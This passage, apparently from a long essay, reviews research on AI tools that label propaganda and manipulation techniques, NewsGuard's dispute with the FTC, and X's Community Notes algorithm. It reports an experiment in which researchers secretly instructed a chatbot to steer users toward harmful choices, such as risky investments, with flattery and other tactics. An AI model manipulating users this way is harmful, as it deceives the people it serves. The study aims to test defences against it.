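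Forethought estimates the cost of running the software for someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the software consults a language model five times about each of the 600 sentences and uses 1,000 tokens each time, it needs 3 million tokens. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, for each hour of reading. Forethought thinks five consultations per sentence is probably excessive, and suggests starting with important or widely read texts. A $100 analysis of a newspaper issue with 10,000 readers would cost one cent per reader.

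Simpler tools already exist. Arizona State University's *When facts aren't enough* describes Skeptik, a browser tool that uses language models to underline nine kinds of fallacy in news articles. It might underline a vague statement in purple and a straw man in red. Clicking the underline opens three layers of help, which explain the problem, offer evidence and counterarguments, and prepare the reader for similar tricks elsewhere. The labels begin with cautious phrases such as "This may be an example of…".

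Skeptik's developers compared its results with published ratings of news outlets and found that it flagged more fallacies in the more biased ones. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the individual labels were right. A crude detector that flagged every angry adjective might produce the same pattern, since partisan outlets probably use more of them.

Apollolytics, from researchers in Zurich and Lausanne, highlights propaganda techniques when the user right-clicks on a page. It can also add context to claims, with links to sources. The developer's page (Jones, *Apollolytics*) includes a warning that the tool may flag content in error. In summer 2026 the page listed 10 users, so tools like this still have little effect on how the public reads the news.

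### The fallacy fork

Better software would not remove every error, because the correct label is not always clear. In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015), the philosophers Maarten Boudry, Fabio Paglieri and Massimo Pigliucci describe a dilemma they call the fallacy fork. If we define a fallacy strictly, as an argument whose form guarantees that it is bad, we hardly ever find one in real life. But a definition loose enough to catch what people really say also catches good arguments.

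An appeal to authority, strictly defined, is a claim that a statement must be true because an expert said it and experts are never wrong. Almost nobody argues that way. A looser definition covers any use of an expert's opinion as support, including reasonable ones, such as a patient telling her husband what her cardiologist advised.

The 2019 corpus defines an appeal to authority fairly strictly, as treating a claim as true simply because an expert supports it, with no other evidence. But its examples are looser and include statements that can be reasonable. One example of an appeal to authority is a report that a former official at the Vatican's embassy in Washington had confirmed a colleague's account. Someone who worked there may know what happened, so his word is some evidence. The example of "bandwagon" is even looser: "Would you vote for Clinton as president? 57% say yes." This is an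 ordinary poll result, which only context could turn into pressure to join the majority. The example of "doubt" is a candidate asking whether his opponent is ready to be mayor, which voters need to consider.

This also helps explain the high counts in some corpora. If half of the sentences in a parliamentary debate use a persuasion technique, most of those techniques are probably part of normal political argument. A reader who takes each label as an accusation will think worse of the speakers than she should.

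One reply is the philosopher Douglas Walton's view that such arguments are reasonable until someone raises a good question about them. When someone appeals to an authority, a listener can ask whether the authority is an expert in the subject, whether other experts agree, and whether anyone is paying her. A label would then help by prompting the right questions, as the Lees' questions for each device did in 1939. This is a good defence of labels that are presented as prompts, but not of a red underline with the word "fallacy", which presents the argument as already judged.

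The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford gave another reply in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007), arguing that supposed fallacies can range from weak to strong depending on the probabilities involved. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about a new drug is as likely to be true as false. An independent expert who endorses 90 percent of true claims of this kind and 30 percent of false ones endorses it. The reader's estimate should rise to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.30), or 75 percent. An endorsement from a paid spokesman who endorses 90 percent of true and false claims alike should leave the estimate at 50 percent.

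Hahn and Oaksford's approach preserves the idea that some appeals to authority are bad, but a detector given only the sentence cannot tell which ones. A good appeal and a bad one could both be worded "Dr Lee says it works." To tell them apart, the detector would need information about who Dr Lee is and how often she has been right.

The fork does not directly apply to techniques that are not arguments. Piskorski and colleagues describe 7 of the 23 techniques this way, those in the "call" and "manipulative wording" groups, which include slogans and loaded language. A slogan, for example, makes no inference that could be valid or invalid. But labeling these techniques can raise a similar problem. "Massacre" is a loaded word, and sometimes it is also accurate. If the definition of loaded language covers every emotional word, it will catch honest reports of terrible events. If it covers only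 words stronger than the facts justify, the annotator has to know the facts.

Boudry and his colleagues are therefore right about a tool that identifies faults from wording. Their argument is much weaker against a tool that names a technique without judging whether it is a fault, though such a tool also tells the reader less.

### Labels that evidence can settle

Some accusations of manipulation are much easier to check than others. Suppose a candidate's leaflet quotes "burglaries doubled" from a police report, but the full sentence is "Burglaries doubled in Mill Lane, from two to four, and fell in every other street." People of any party who compare the two can see that the quotation misleads, even if they define propaganda differently.

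| Label | Evidence that would help | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Misquotation | The original words | Very little |
| Selective quotation | The whole passage | Whether the omitted part changes the meaning |
| Misleading statistic | The data and how someone collected them | Which comparison is fair |
| Straw man | The opponent's own statement | Whether the paraphrase is close enough |
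| False dilemma | A workable third option | Whether that option is realistic |
| Appeal to fear | The size of the danger | How much fear it deserves |
| Loaded language | The events described | Whether a milder word would be more accurate |

Da San Martino and his colleagues limited the 2019 corpus to techniques that annotators could judge without outside information. This made the marking practical, but it excluded cases that outside information would have settled. Annotators had to decide how emotional a word was or whether a question was fair, which may partly explain why they agreed so little.

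Forethought's proposal includes a tool for the top of the table, a "cite-checker" that would compare a claim with the work it cites and show the two passages together. The tool could still make mistakes, such as finding the wrong edition of a report, but the reader could see them for herself. She can't check a "loaded language" label this way because there is no original to compare it with.

A cite-checker can't check a claim that has no citation. The leaflet about Mill Lane named its source, but the rival candidate's sentence about burglary did not. Software could search for the police figures anyway, but it would have to choose which years and area to compare, and the candidate could reasonably dispute that choice.

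## What readers do when AI labels are on the page

Researchers at the University of Zurich began testing propaganda labels on news readers with ClarifAI, a tool that uses a language model to find propaganda in an article and explain each label. In *Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical*, Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2024) report an online experiment in which the tool encouraged people to read more critically, and they stress the value of its explanations. On its project page, *ClarifAI*, the university promises that the tool helps readers understand why the propaganda it finds is misleading, which is more than a technique label can show.

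The experiment left open whether readers would keep the habit after they stopped using the tool. Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, tested this with 506 people and a newer tool.

### One article with the tool, one without

The newer tool is a browser extension that works much like Apollolytics. When a reader selects text, the language model GPT-4o checks it for 14 propaganda techniques and explains each one it finds. The tool can also write a short background note from a Google search, excluding websites that the news-rating service Media Bias/Fact Check rates "questionable".

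The researchers instruct the model to take care not to find propaganda where there is none. Their instructions for the background note are less neutral. They describe the selected text as potentially misleading and ask for a "Misinformation Explanation", even though a reader might select an accurate sentence.

Hoferer and colleagues thought of the labels as an inoculation, so they gave five randomly chosen groups different "doses".

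| Group | Help received | Readers | Returned after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 100 | 82 |
| Low dose | An overview of the 14 techniques | 103 | 86 |
| Medium dose I | Labels and explanations | 102 | 81 |
| Medium dose II | Labels and background notes | 101 | 87 |
| High dose | Labels, explanations and background notes | 100 | 88 |

The three groups with the tool used it on one article and then read a second article without it. The control and low-dose groups read only the second article. A week later, everyone who returned read a third article without any help.

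To measure critical thinking, the researchers asked participants six questions after each article. The questions were based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. One asked whether reading had felt more like a "quick skim" or a "slow, careful read", and another whether thinking had felt easy or had taken significant mental effort. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

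All three groups scored higher than the control group while using the tool. The published test statistics imply differences of about 0.33 standard deviations for labels with explanations, 0.28 for labels with background notes and 0.52 for labels with both. When these readers read the second article without the tool, their scores dropped (*p* < .001 in each group), and no group differed detectably from any other.

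The gain is less certain than it looks, because the readers with the tool and the control group read different articles. If the first article took more concentration, the groups with the tool would score higher on it than the control group scored on the second article, and their scores would fall when they read the second article themselves, even if the tool did nothing. Hoferer and colleagues found this pattern. A standard reading formula rated the articles equally difficult, but the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. Another group that read the first article without the tool would have shown whether the tool or the article raised the scores. The earlier ClarifAI experiment makes a real effect of the tool more likely.

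The scale is a bigger problem. Someone who has to read an article, several highlighted labels and an explanation of each will probably report reading more slowly and with more effort, which could mean that she judged the article better or just that she had more to read. Hoferer and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that people with the tool automatically interacted more with the article.

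Participants also judged whether particular passages contained propaganda. Readers who had used the tool felt more aware of propaganda techniques but were no better at this task. The tool's own labels were used as the correct answers for the propagandistic passages, so a reader who rightly disagreed with a label was marked wrong.

A week later, the group that had received labels and background notes, but no explanations, scored higher on critical thinking than the control group (*p* = .033). This was the only sign of a lasting effect, and with ten pairs of groups to compare, it could easily be chance. Hoferer and colleagues reasonably conclude that a single use of the tool has no lasting benefit.

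### Labels as spectacles

Hoferer and colleagues suggest that participants used the tool as a "crutch". Relying on the tool doesn't mean it has failed, just as spectacles haven't failed if their owner can't read small print without them. A browser extension can stay on a reader's computer for years, so it seems fair to ask only that it help while it is switched on. A school course has to meet a higher standard, because students no longer have the teacher once it ends.

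If the labels worked like spectacles, readers should have believed more of what was true or less of what was false while they had the tool. Hoferer and colleagues did not measure either. Their six questions were more like asking a patient whether she looked harder at the eye chart than checking whether she read more letters correctly with her new lenses. The study therefore doesn't show that the tool succeeds as an aid, though it gives fairly good evidence that using it once does not work as a lesson.

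An aid also helps only where it is available, and readers will still meet unlabeled fear appeals on television, in leaflets and in conversation. A reader who has learned nothing from the labels has no way of noticing when one is wrong.

Earlier experiments came closer to testing whether people judge news better with help. Horne, Nevo and colleagues (2019), in *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles*, gave 654 people AI assistance that explained which features of an article it had relied on. The assistance made their judgements of reliability and bias more accurate, though it helped some people more than others. In *Newsalyze* (2021), a large experiment with a page of news summaries, visual markers of slanted coverage strongly increased readers' awareness of bias. Both experiments tested people while they had the help, whereas later researchers tested them after removing it.

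### Highlighting biased words, then removing the highlights

*Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on bias labels, which mark slanted wording without naming a technique. In the first, 470 people judged whether each of 23 sentences was biased. One group saw yellow highlights on sentences that trained annotators had called biased, another saw highlights chosen by a language model, and a control group saw none. Everyone then judged 23 new sentences without highlights.

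People who had seen the human labels agreed with the annotators on the new sentences more often than the control group did, by 0.25 standard deviations. The difference for the AI labels was 0.21, which was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .077). The two results are too close to show that people learn more from human labels. The control group also improved with practice.

In the second experiment, 846 people compared two articles about the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, an American accused of murder after shooting three men during a protest. The researchers had added different amounts of biased wording to each article. Some participants saw biased phrases underlined, some saw whole sentences shaded, and some saw markings on words typical of the political left or right. All the participants later marked the biased parts of an unlabelled article about the launch of the James Webb telescope.

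Participants who had seen underlined phrases did best on the telescope article. Shaded sentences helped only those who had not seen underlined phrases, so the benefit seems to come from marking the exact words. The markings for political language slightly reduced accuracy.

The results were reversed while the labels were still visible. People who saw the political markings correctly chose the more biased article 71 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for people who didn't, and no other kind of label made a detectable difference. The political markings helped while they were visible but did slight harm afterwards, whereas the underlined phrases helped only afterwards. A company that tested labels only while they were on the page could choose the wrong ones for teaching, and a school that tested them only after they were removed could choose the wrong ones for helping people as they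 read.

Spinde and colleagues found that participants learned, while Hoferer and colleagues did not, probably because Spinde's participants had more practice. In Spinde's first experiment, people judged 23 sentences themselves, with the label beside each one, and then did the same task again. Hoferer's readers saw labels on one article. But Spinde and colleagues tested people straight away, so the gains may not last any longer than those from a short video.

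Their measure of accuracy, F1, also has a weakness. It combines precision and recall, and readers can score higher on it just by being more suspicious. If half of the sentences are biased, a reader who calls every sentence biased has 50 percent precision and 100 percent recall, for an F1 score of 0.67. A more careful reader who correctly judges 60 percent of both the biased and the unbiased sentences scores only 0.60. Some of the improvement could therefore come from readers being more ready to see bias.

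### A trial that measured belief

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether technique labels protect people's beliefs. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments for a person who asked about managing money. The chatbot could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

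About half of the participants saw labels. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the tactic's name, how it might be affecting them, and the hidden motive it might serve.

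Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without labels moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those with labels. The difference is half a standard deviation, and it is much better evidence than a reader's feeling of having read carefully.

The labelled group did this with little confrontation. About 40 percent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the chatbot's motives. People more often questioned its arguments or said its advice did not suit their circumstances.

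But the labels were better than any a reader could get today, because the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply and the software took the labels from that plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with their own labels was only 0.01 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment shows what accurate labels might achieve, and a real browser tool would do worse.

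The labels also revealed the chatbot's hidden motives, which a technique label doesn't do. For the sentence about burglary and the mayor, an equivalent label would combine a technique label ("appeal to fear") with a source label ("the rival candidate's campaign wants your vote"). Smith and colleagues tested the notice, the tags, the explanations and the motives together, so any one of them could have produced most of the effect.

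The trial also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether the labels improved discernment or only made people doubt the chatbot.

One result suggests that some of the doubt spread to AI assistants in general. At the end, the researchers told everyone that the chatbot had been manipulating them and asked about such assistants. Belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind had fallen about 0.3 standard deviations further among people who had seen the labels than among those who had not. The other three questions about AI assistants showed no such difference. The larger drop may reflect a sensible lesson about AI assistants or general scepticism.

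A better test would put technique labels on both true and false material. Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama (2025) did this in *Flagging Emotional Manipulation*, showing 945 Americans health posts with "manipulative content" warnings. They report that people's reactions differed with the type of label.

### Wrong labels on true statements

Experiments on AI fact-checks have tested how wrong labels affect readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check under each headline, another could choose whether to see it, a third saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw only the headlines.

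ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers for 13.

The AI's fact-checks did not improve discernment. Among people who had to see them, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points.

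ChatGPT's wrong verdicts lowered belief in the four true headlines it had called false by almost 13 points. These were a fifth of the true headlines, so the average loss across all the true headlines was about 2.6 points. The harm from wrong labels therefore depends heavily on how often they occur, and detectors of manipulation techniques still make many mistakes.

It is unclear how much of this applies to technique labels, which don't indicate whether a claim is true. A false positive should do little harm to a reader who understands that, but a reader who takes "appeal to fear" to mean "false" could be misled even by correct labels.

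Technique labels may also fail to match human fact-checks because they give readers no reason to believe anything. The fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which rose by almost 16 points, while belief in false ones hardly changed. A fact-checker can confirm that a surprising headline is correct, but a technique label can improve discernment only by leading readers to doubt the right passages.

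Users may also trust a tool without understanding it. Clos, McClaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *LOOM*, describe a browser extension that flags five features of language as possible signs of misinformation. The features include frequent use of "I" and "you", superlatives such as "greatest", and subjective words such as "amazing". These are weak signs. The researchers cite some studies that found pronouns more common in false texts and others that found them less common.

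Twelve people tried LOOM for 30 minutes. Half of them disagreed that its information was easy to understand, and several could not tell what its scores meant. Yet 10 of the 11 who answered the question said they trusted it to detect the language of misinformation, though some noticed that it had flagged accurate content. Clos and colleagues asked only for opinions of the tool, so their study can't show whether anyone judged an article better with it. With so few participants, the study proves little about users in general, but it gives a reason not to treat good reviews as evidence that labels work.

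### The sentences without a label

Labels can also change how people read unlabeled content. A reader who sees warnings on some headlines may assume that someone has checked the rest and found nothing wrong. In the experiments reported in *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), warnings on some false headlines led people to rate headlines without warnings as more accurate. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because people could then see that a headline with no mark had not been checked.

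Some extra trust in unlabelled text is reasonable. The example detector from the previous section left 85 of an article's 100 sentences unlabelled. Only 4 of those 85 use a technique, so an unlabelled sentence has about a 5 percent chance of using one, down from 10 percent before the software ran.

That calculation is only about techniques, so it gives the reader no reason to think that an unlabelled sentence is true. A reader who took the absence of labels as a sign of honesty would probably trust the calm paragraph that worried Neil Postman.

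The remedy that worked for headlines is hard to apply to manipulation labels. A designer could mark some sentences "checked, no technique found", but readers might easily mistake that for a fact-check. It would probably be safer to say clearly, near the labels, that the software has not checked whether anything on the page is true.

DeVerna and colleagues found something similar when ChatGPT gave uncertain answers. Belief in the two false headlines that received such answers was 9 points higher than in the control group. Perhaps people reasoned that a false story would have been easy to expose. Two headlines are too few to support a general rule, but the result is a reason to test cautious labels, such as Skeptik's "This may be an example of…", before assuming they are harmless.

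Neither Hoferer and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues measured belief in unlabelled passages separately. An experimenter could easily do this by planting a plainly worded false statement in an article, labelling the emotional sentences around it for half of the readers, and comparing how many people in each half believed the statement.

### Relying on the tool

Readers who keep using a tool may stop judging for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, participants judged whether captioned news pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed the same items with a chatbot that could search the web, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

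With the chatbot's help, participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items alone right afterwards, their accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was on fake items, so by the end participants were mistaking more fakes for real items. They seem to have become less suspicious, whereas critics of propaganda lessons worried that students would doubt everything.

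The decline is worrying, but the experiment had no group that took the same tests without a chatbot. People might have done worse in a third 40-minute session because they were bored, and Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause. When participants judged items at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, their accuracy fell by only 7 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. That looks more like tiredness or dependence within a session than a lasting loss of ability. Still, after three sessions with a persuasive and accurate chatbot, there was no detectable improvement in what participants could do alone.

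The researchers made sure the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, was accurate by testing it on 55 items beforehand and removing the six it got wrong. This was a sensible way to study learning, but it removed wrong answers, the kind of case that did harm in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. Getting 49 of 55 right is far better than ChatGPT 3.5's record on true headlines, though the tasks differed. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 percent of their conversations. If the chatbot had argued just as persuasively for a wrong answer, many who started with the right one might have given it up.

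The conversations also hint at how to design a labelling tool. On fake items, participants did better before receiving help when the chatbot tended to ask guiding questions, and worse when it gave the answer away at the start. During the assisted part of the session, guiding questions went with slightly lower accuracy. These are only correlations, and the researchers looked at many of them, but they fit the results of Spinde and colleagues, whose participants had to judge each sentence themselves and learned something. Both results give some support to a tool that makes readers guess before it shows its answer, though some readers would find this annoying.

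### Labels that identify only the author

Another kind of label tells readers that AI wrote a text. The European Union's AI Act requires such labels on some AI-generated content, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar rules. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these labels make people harder to persuade.

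The researchers registered their plan in advance and surveyed 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

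The messages raised support for the policies by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but it did not detectably change how much the messages persuaded them. Compared with no label, its estimated effect was 0.1 points, with a plausible range of -1.7 to 2.0. It also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Older participants were somewhat less persuaded by a message labelled as AI than by one labelled as human.

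This is good evidence against relying on AI-authorship labels to reduce persuasion, at least for messages of this kind, but it does not show that readers would also ignore technique labels. Knowing that a machine wrote an argument for paying student athletes does not reveal anything wrong with the argument. Good reasons should be just as convincing from a machine, so the participants may have responded sensibly. A technique label, however, marks particular words for the reader to examine.

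The messages were also unusually respectable for propaganda research, because Gallegos and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to persuade with evidence and expert endorsements and then corrected its factual errors. A detector might have marked the endorsements as appeals to authority. A useful next experiment would add that label to the same messages, ideally with half of the experts invented. If the label lowered support equally whether the experts were real or invented, readers would be learning from it to distrust experts.

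## Who decides what is labelled, and how partisans respond

In these experiments the researchers chose what to label, and no candidate lost votes and no newspaper lost money as a result. A company that labels real articles makes the same choices about people who can complain, sue or ask a government for help. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, has its own staff make those choices, while the social network X relies on volunteers with different political views through its Community Notes programme. Neither labels manipulation techniques, but both have dealt for years with the arguments that a technique labeller would face.

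### NewsGuard's ratings and advertisers' money

NewsGuard began in 2018 and now rates more than 35,000 publishers. Its analysts score each site on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects errors and discloses its owners, and publish their reasons along with the site's comments. Readers can see the scores in a browser extension, and advertisers buy them to keep their brands off disreputable sites, which is hard to do by hand. According to NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), an average automated ad campaign runs on 44,000 websites, and in one year the insurer Geico was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a Russian government propaganda site.

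The ratings seem to help readers less than one might expect. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett and colleagues (2022) asked a random subset of a sample of Americans to install the extension. On average, it did not measurably improve the news they read or correct their false beliefs, though the heaviest readers of unreliable sites moved towards better ones. A low score may therefore hurt a site more through its advertisers than through its readers, and the political fight has been about the advertisers.

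### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition law. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly illegally, "to censor the speech of conservative and independent media". A month later he called for an investigation and said that the company "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. He became the FTC's chairman in January 2025.

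The table lists the later events in order, based on both sides' filings and U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | The FTC demands NewsGuard's records back to 2018, in 31 categories |
| 23 June 2025 | The FTC lets the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival IPG, on condition that the merged company makes no agreements to steer advertising by political viewpoint |
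| 26 September 2025 | The FTC rewords the condition to cover views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on journalistic standards |
| 16 January 2026 | NewsGuard, having handed over 41,183 pages, petitions the FTC to cancel the demand |
| 6 February 2026 | NewsGuard sues the FTC and Ferguson |
| March 2026 | The FTC rejects the petition |
| Mid-April 2026 | The FTC settles with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and withdraws its demand |
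| Soon afterwards | Judge Dabney Friedrich refuses a preliminary injunction, and NewsGuard appeals |

Ferguson set out the agency's case in the March decision, *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers, using shared lists of "unsafe" sites. The demand to NewsGuard was one of seventeen still outstanding. Ferguson reasoned that the agency would have sent it regardless of what NewsGuard had said, because the other recipients had not published what NewsGuard had. He also noted that the company had not claimed to have changed its behaviour in response.

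NewsGuard called the investigation retaliation for journalism protected by the First Amendment. It cited Ferguson's own statements and said its legal bills had exceeded 28 percent of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. It also objected to changes to the Omnicom condition. Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard rating, had complained to the FTC that the first version would not cover NewsGuard. In his order, Ferguson confirms that the agency reworded the condition after comments from Newsmax and others, but says that the aim was to stop collusion and that the condition covers every such rating firm.

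The worry about boycotts is separate from the accusation of bias. Competing agencies that secretly agreed to withhold advertising from a website might break the law even if their list was fair, while a single advertiser that relied on a badly biased list would not be colluding with anyone. The reworded condition covers more than boycotts, because it treats a judgement that a story is false as a political viewpoint. Under the later settlement, an agency may still use such judgements if the advertiser explicitly asks for them, so the ratings remain legal to buy, but NewsGuard has to persuade advertisers one at a time.

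NewsGuard answered the charge of bias by saying that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than the *Daily Kos*. These examples refute the claim that the left gets a "free pass" as a general rule, but they do not show that the ratings are fair overall, because the company picked three pairs from thousands of sites. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that separate organisations' ratings largely agree. This makes it less likely that one rater has a grudge against particular outlets, though the raters could all share the same leaning.

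The case continued after the FTC withdrew its demand. In a court filing quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the FTC said the agency settlement had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard". NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse, because three more of its potential customers now faced the same limits as Omnicom. Friedrich denied the injunction because she thought NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but she left it free to ask again. According to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026), the company asked the appeals court on 30 June to reverse her decision. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that by early October a panel of that court had questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm. At that point no court had decided whether the FTC had retaliated against NewsGuard.

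Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that received a similar demand, did better. A judge blocked the demand in August 2025, and in October the D.C. Circuit (2025) declined to lift the block while the FTC appealed. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) records that the watchdog dropped its case in May 2026 after the FTC promised never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. That outcome strengthens NewsGuard's argument about Ferguson's motives, but NewsGuard, unlike Media Matters, could not point to a particular article that had angered people.

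Like the Dies Committee's inquiry into the Institute, the investigation harmed its target before anyone had proved anything. It also showed that a government can limit a labeller's reach by dealing with only a few companies, in this case four advertising groups.

### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Until early 2022 a simple majority decided which notes everyone else would see. In March of that year the platform introduced a "bridging algorithm", which looks for notes that appeal to people with different points of view. Meta has since modelled its own programme on X's.

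The software tries to predict every rating that every volunteer has given, counting helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It uses this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean is the same for everybody. Leniency is higher for raters who like most notes. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint number, which is positive at one end of a scale and negative at the other. The product of these numbers raises the prediction when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. Note helpfulness is the approval that the other terms don't account for.

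The software estimates volunteers' viewpoints from their ratings, without being told who is a Democrat or a Republican. It starts with arbitrary numbers, compares its predictions with the real ratings, and adjusts the numbers repeatedly to shrink the errors. Volunteers who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint scores. The software also penalises large values, more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoint, so if partisanship can explain a note's popularity, the formula attributes it to partisanship. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, a note appears once its helpfulness score passes 0.40.

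Suppose two notes each receive 100 ratings, 90 of them "helpful". For simplicity, assume an overall mean of 0.4, a leniency of 0 for every rater, and a viewpoint of −1 for raters on the left and +1 for those on the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 90 of 90 | 45 of 50 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 0 of 10 | 45 of 50 |
| Note viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
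| Note helpfulness | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Appears on the post? | No | Yes |

For note A, the prediction has to be 1 for raters on the left and 0 for raters on the right. With helpfulness *h* and viewpoint *v*, that means 0.4 + *h* − *v* = 1 and 0.4 + *h* + *v* = 0. Adding the two equations gives 0.8 + 2*h* = 1, so *h* is 0.10. Another thousand approving ratings from the left would not change that. Even with unanimous support on the left, the average rating from the right would have to pass 0.6 before the note could appear. (The real system adds the penalties and several further checks, so its numbers would differ.)

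Note A may be accurate. The formula does not measure truth, so it would also pass a mistake that both sides shared. Notes that pass tend to be accurate on at least some subjects, according to research cited in *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages. The same study points out that bridging does not address bias by omission. If no volunteer writes a note on a misleading post, the formula has nothing to score.

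### Partisan raters, unseen notes and late ones

The volunteers behave like partisans. In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that the programme's early users were more likely to call a post misleading or a note unhelpful when its writer was on the other political side.

Changing the formula may also have changed how raters behaved. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) examined ratings around the switch in March 2022 and reported less polarisation afterwards. X had told raters about the new rule in a banner, so they had some reason to stop voting as a bloc. But X announced the rule as part of an expansion of the programme, so it is harder to attribute all of the change to the formula.

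Most notes never appear because of the agreement requirement. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, counted about 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90 percent had not been published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share rated helpful has mostly fallen since May 2024, and warns that writers may give up if nobody sees their work. Some unpublished notes are wrong, some duplicate others and some were written to argue that a post needs no note, so not all of them are lost corrections. Still, readers can infer very little from the absence of a note.

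Notes also arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) estimates that reposts fall by about 46 percent once a note appears, but by only about 12 percent over the whole life of a post, because most sharing happens before the note appears.

### Notes written by AI

In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets AI programs propose notes, which human volunteers still rate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a system built for this. It picks out posts that seem to need a note, samples up to three drafts from each of several writing models, and submits the best draft from each. After 45 minutes, when more people may have asked for a note, it scores the post again and can make another attempt. If a published draft has not received a "helpful" rating after one hour, or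 after three, the system may rewrite it. Another model tracks the ratings and deletes drafts that look unlikely to succeed.

This should reduce the delay, and its designers want volunteers' ratings to guide what it writes. But they tuned it to maximise the number of notes that pass, which it can do by choosing easy posts. A note on a fake photograph of a shark on a motorway is more likely to pass than one on a half-true claim about immigration. Deleting weak drafts could also raise the share of notes that are published without giving readers any more notes.

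Research on the subject tends to use the same measure. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares notes by people, notes by AI, and collaborative notes that go through several versions, and scores them with the formula's own helpfulness term. A higher score means that more people on both sides of the divide accept the note, but measuring its accuracy would require checking it against the facts.

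Forethought proposes extending notes to suspect claims anywhere on the internet. Classifiers would predict whether a broad range of readers would find a note helpful, so that it could appear before anyone had voted, and readers' actual reactions would later be used to correct the classifiers. Forethought estimates the cost at 1 to 10 cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. But in the first hours, which matter most, readers would be relying on a model's guess about how a mixed group of people would rate the note.

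### Warnings from people one distrusts

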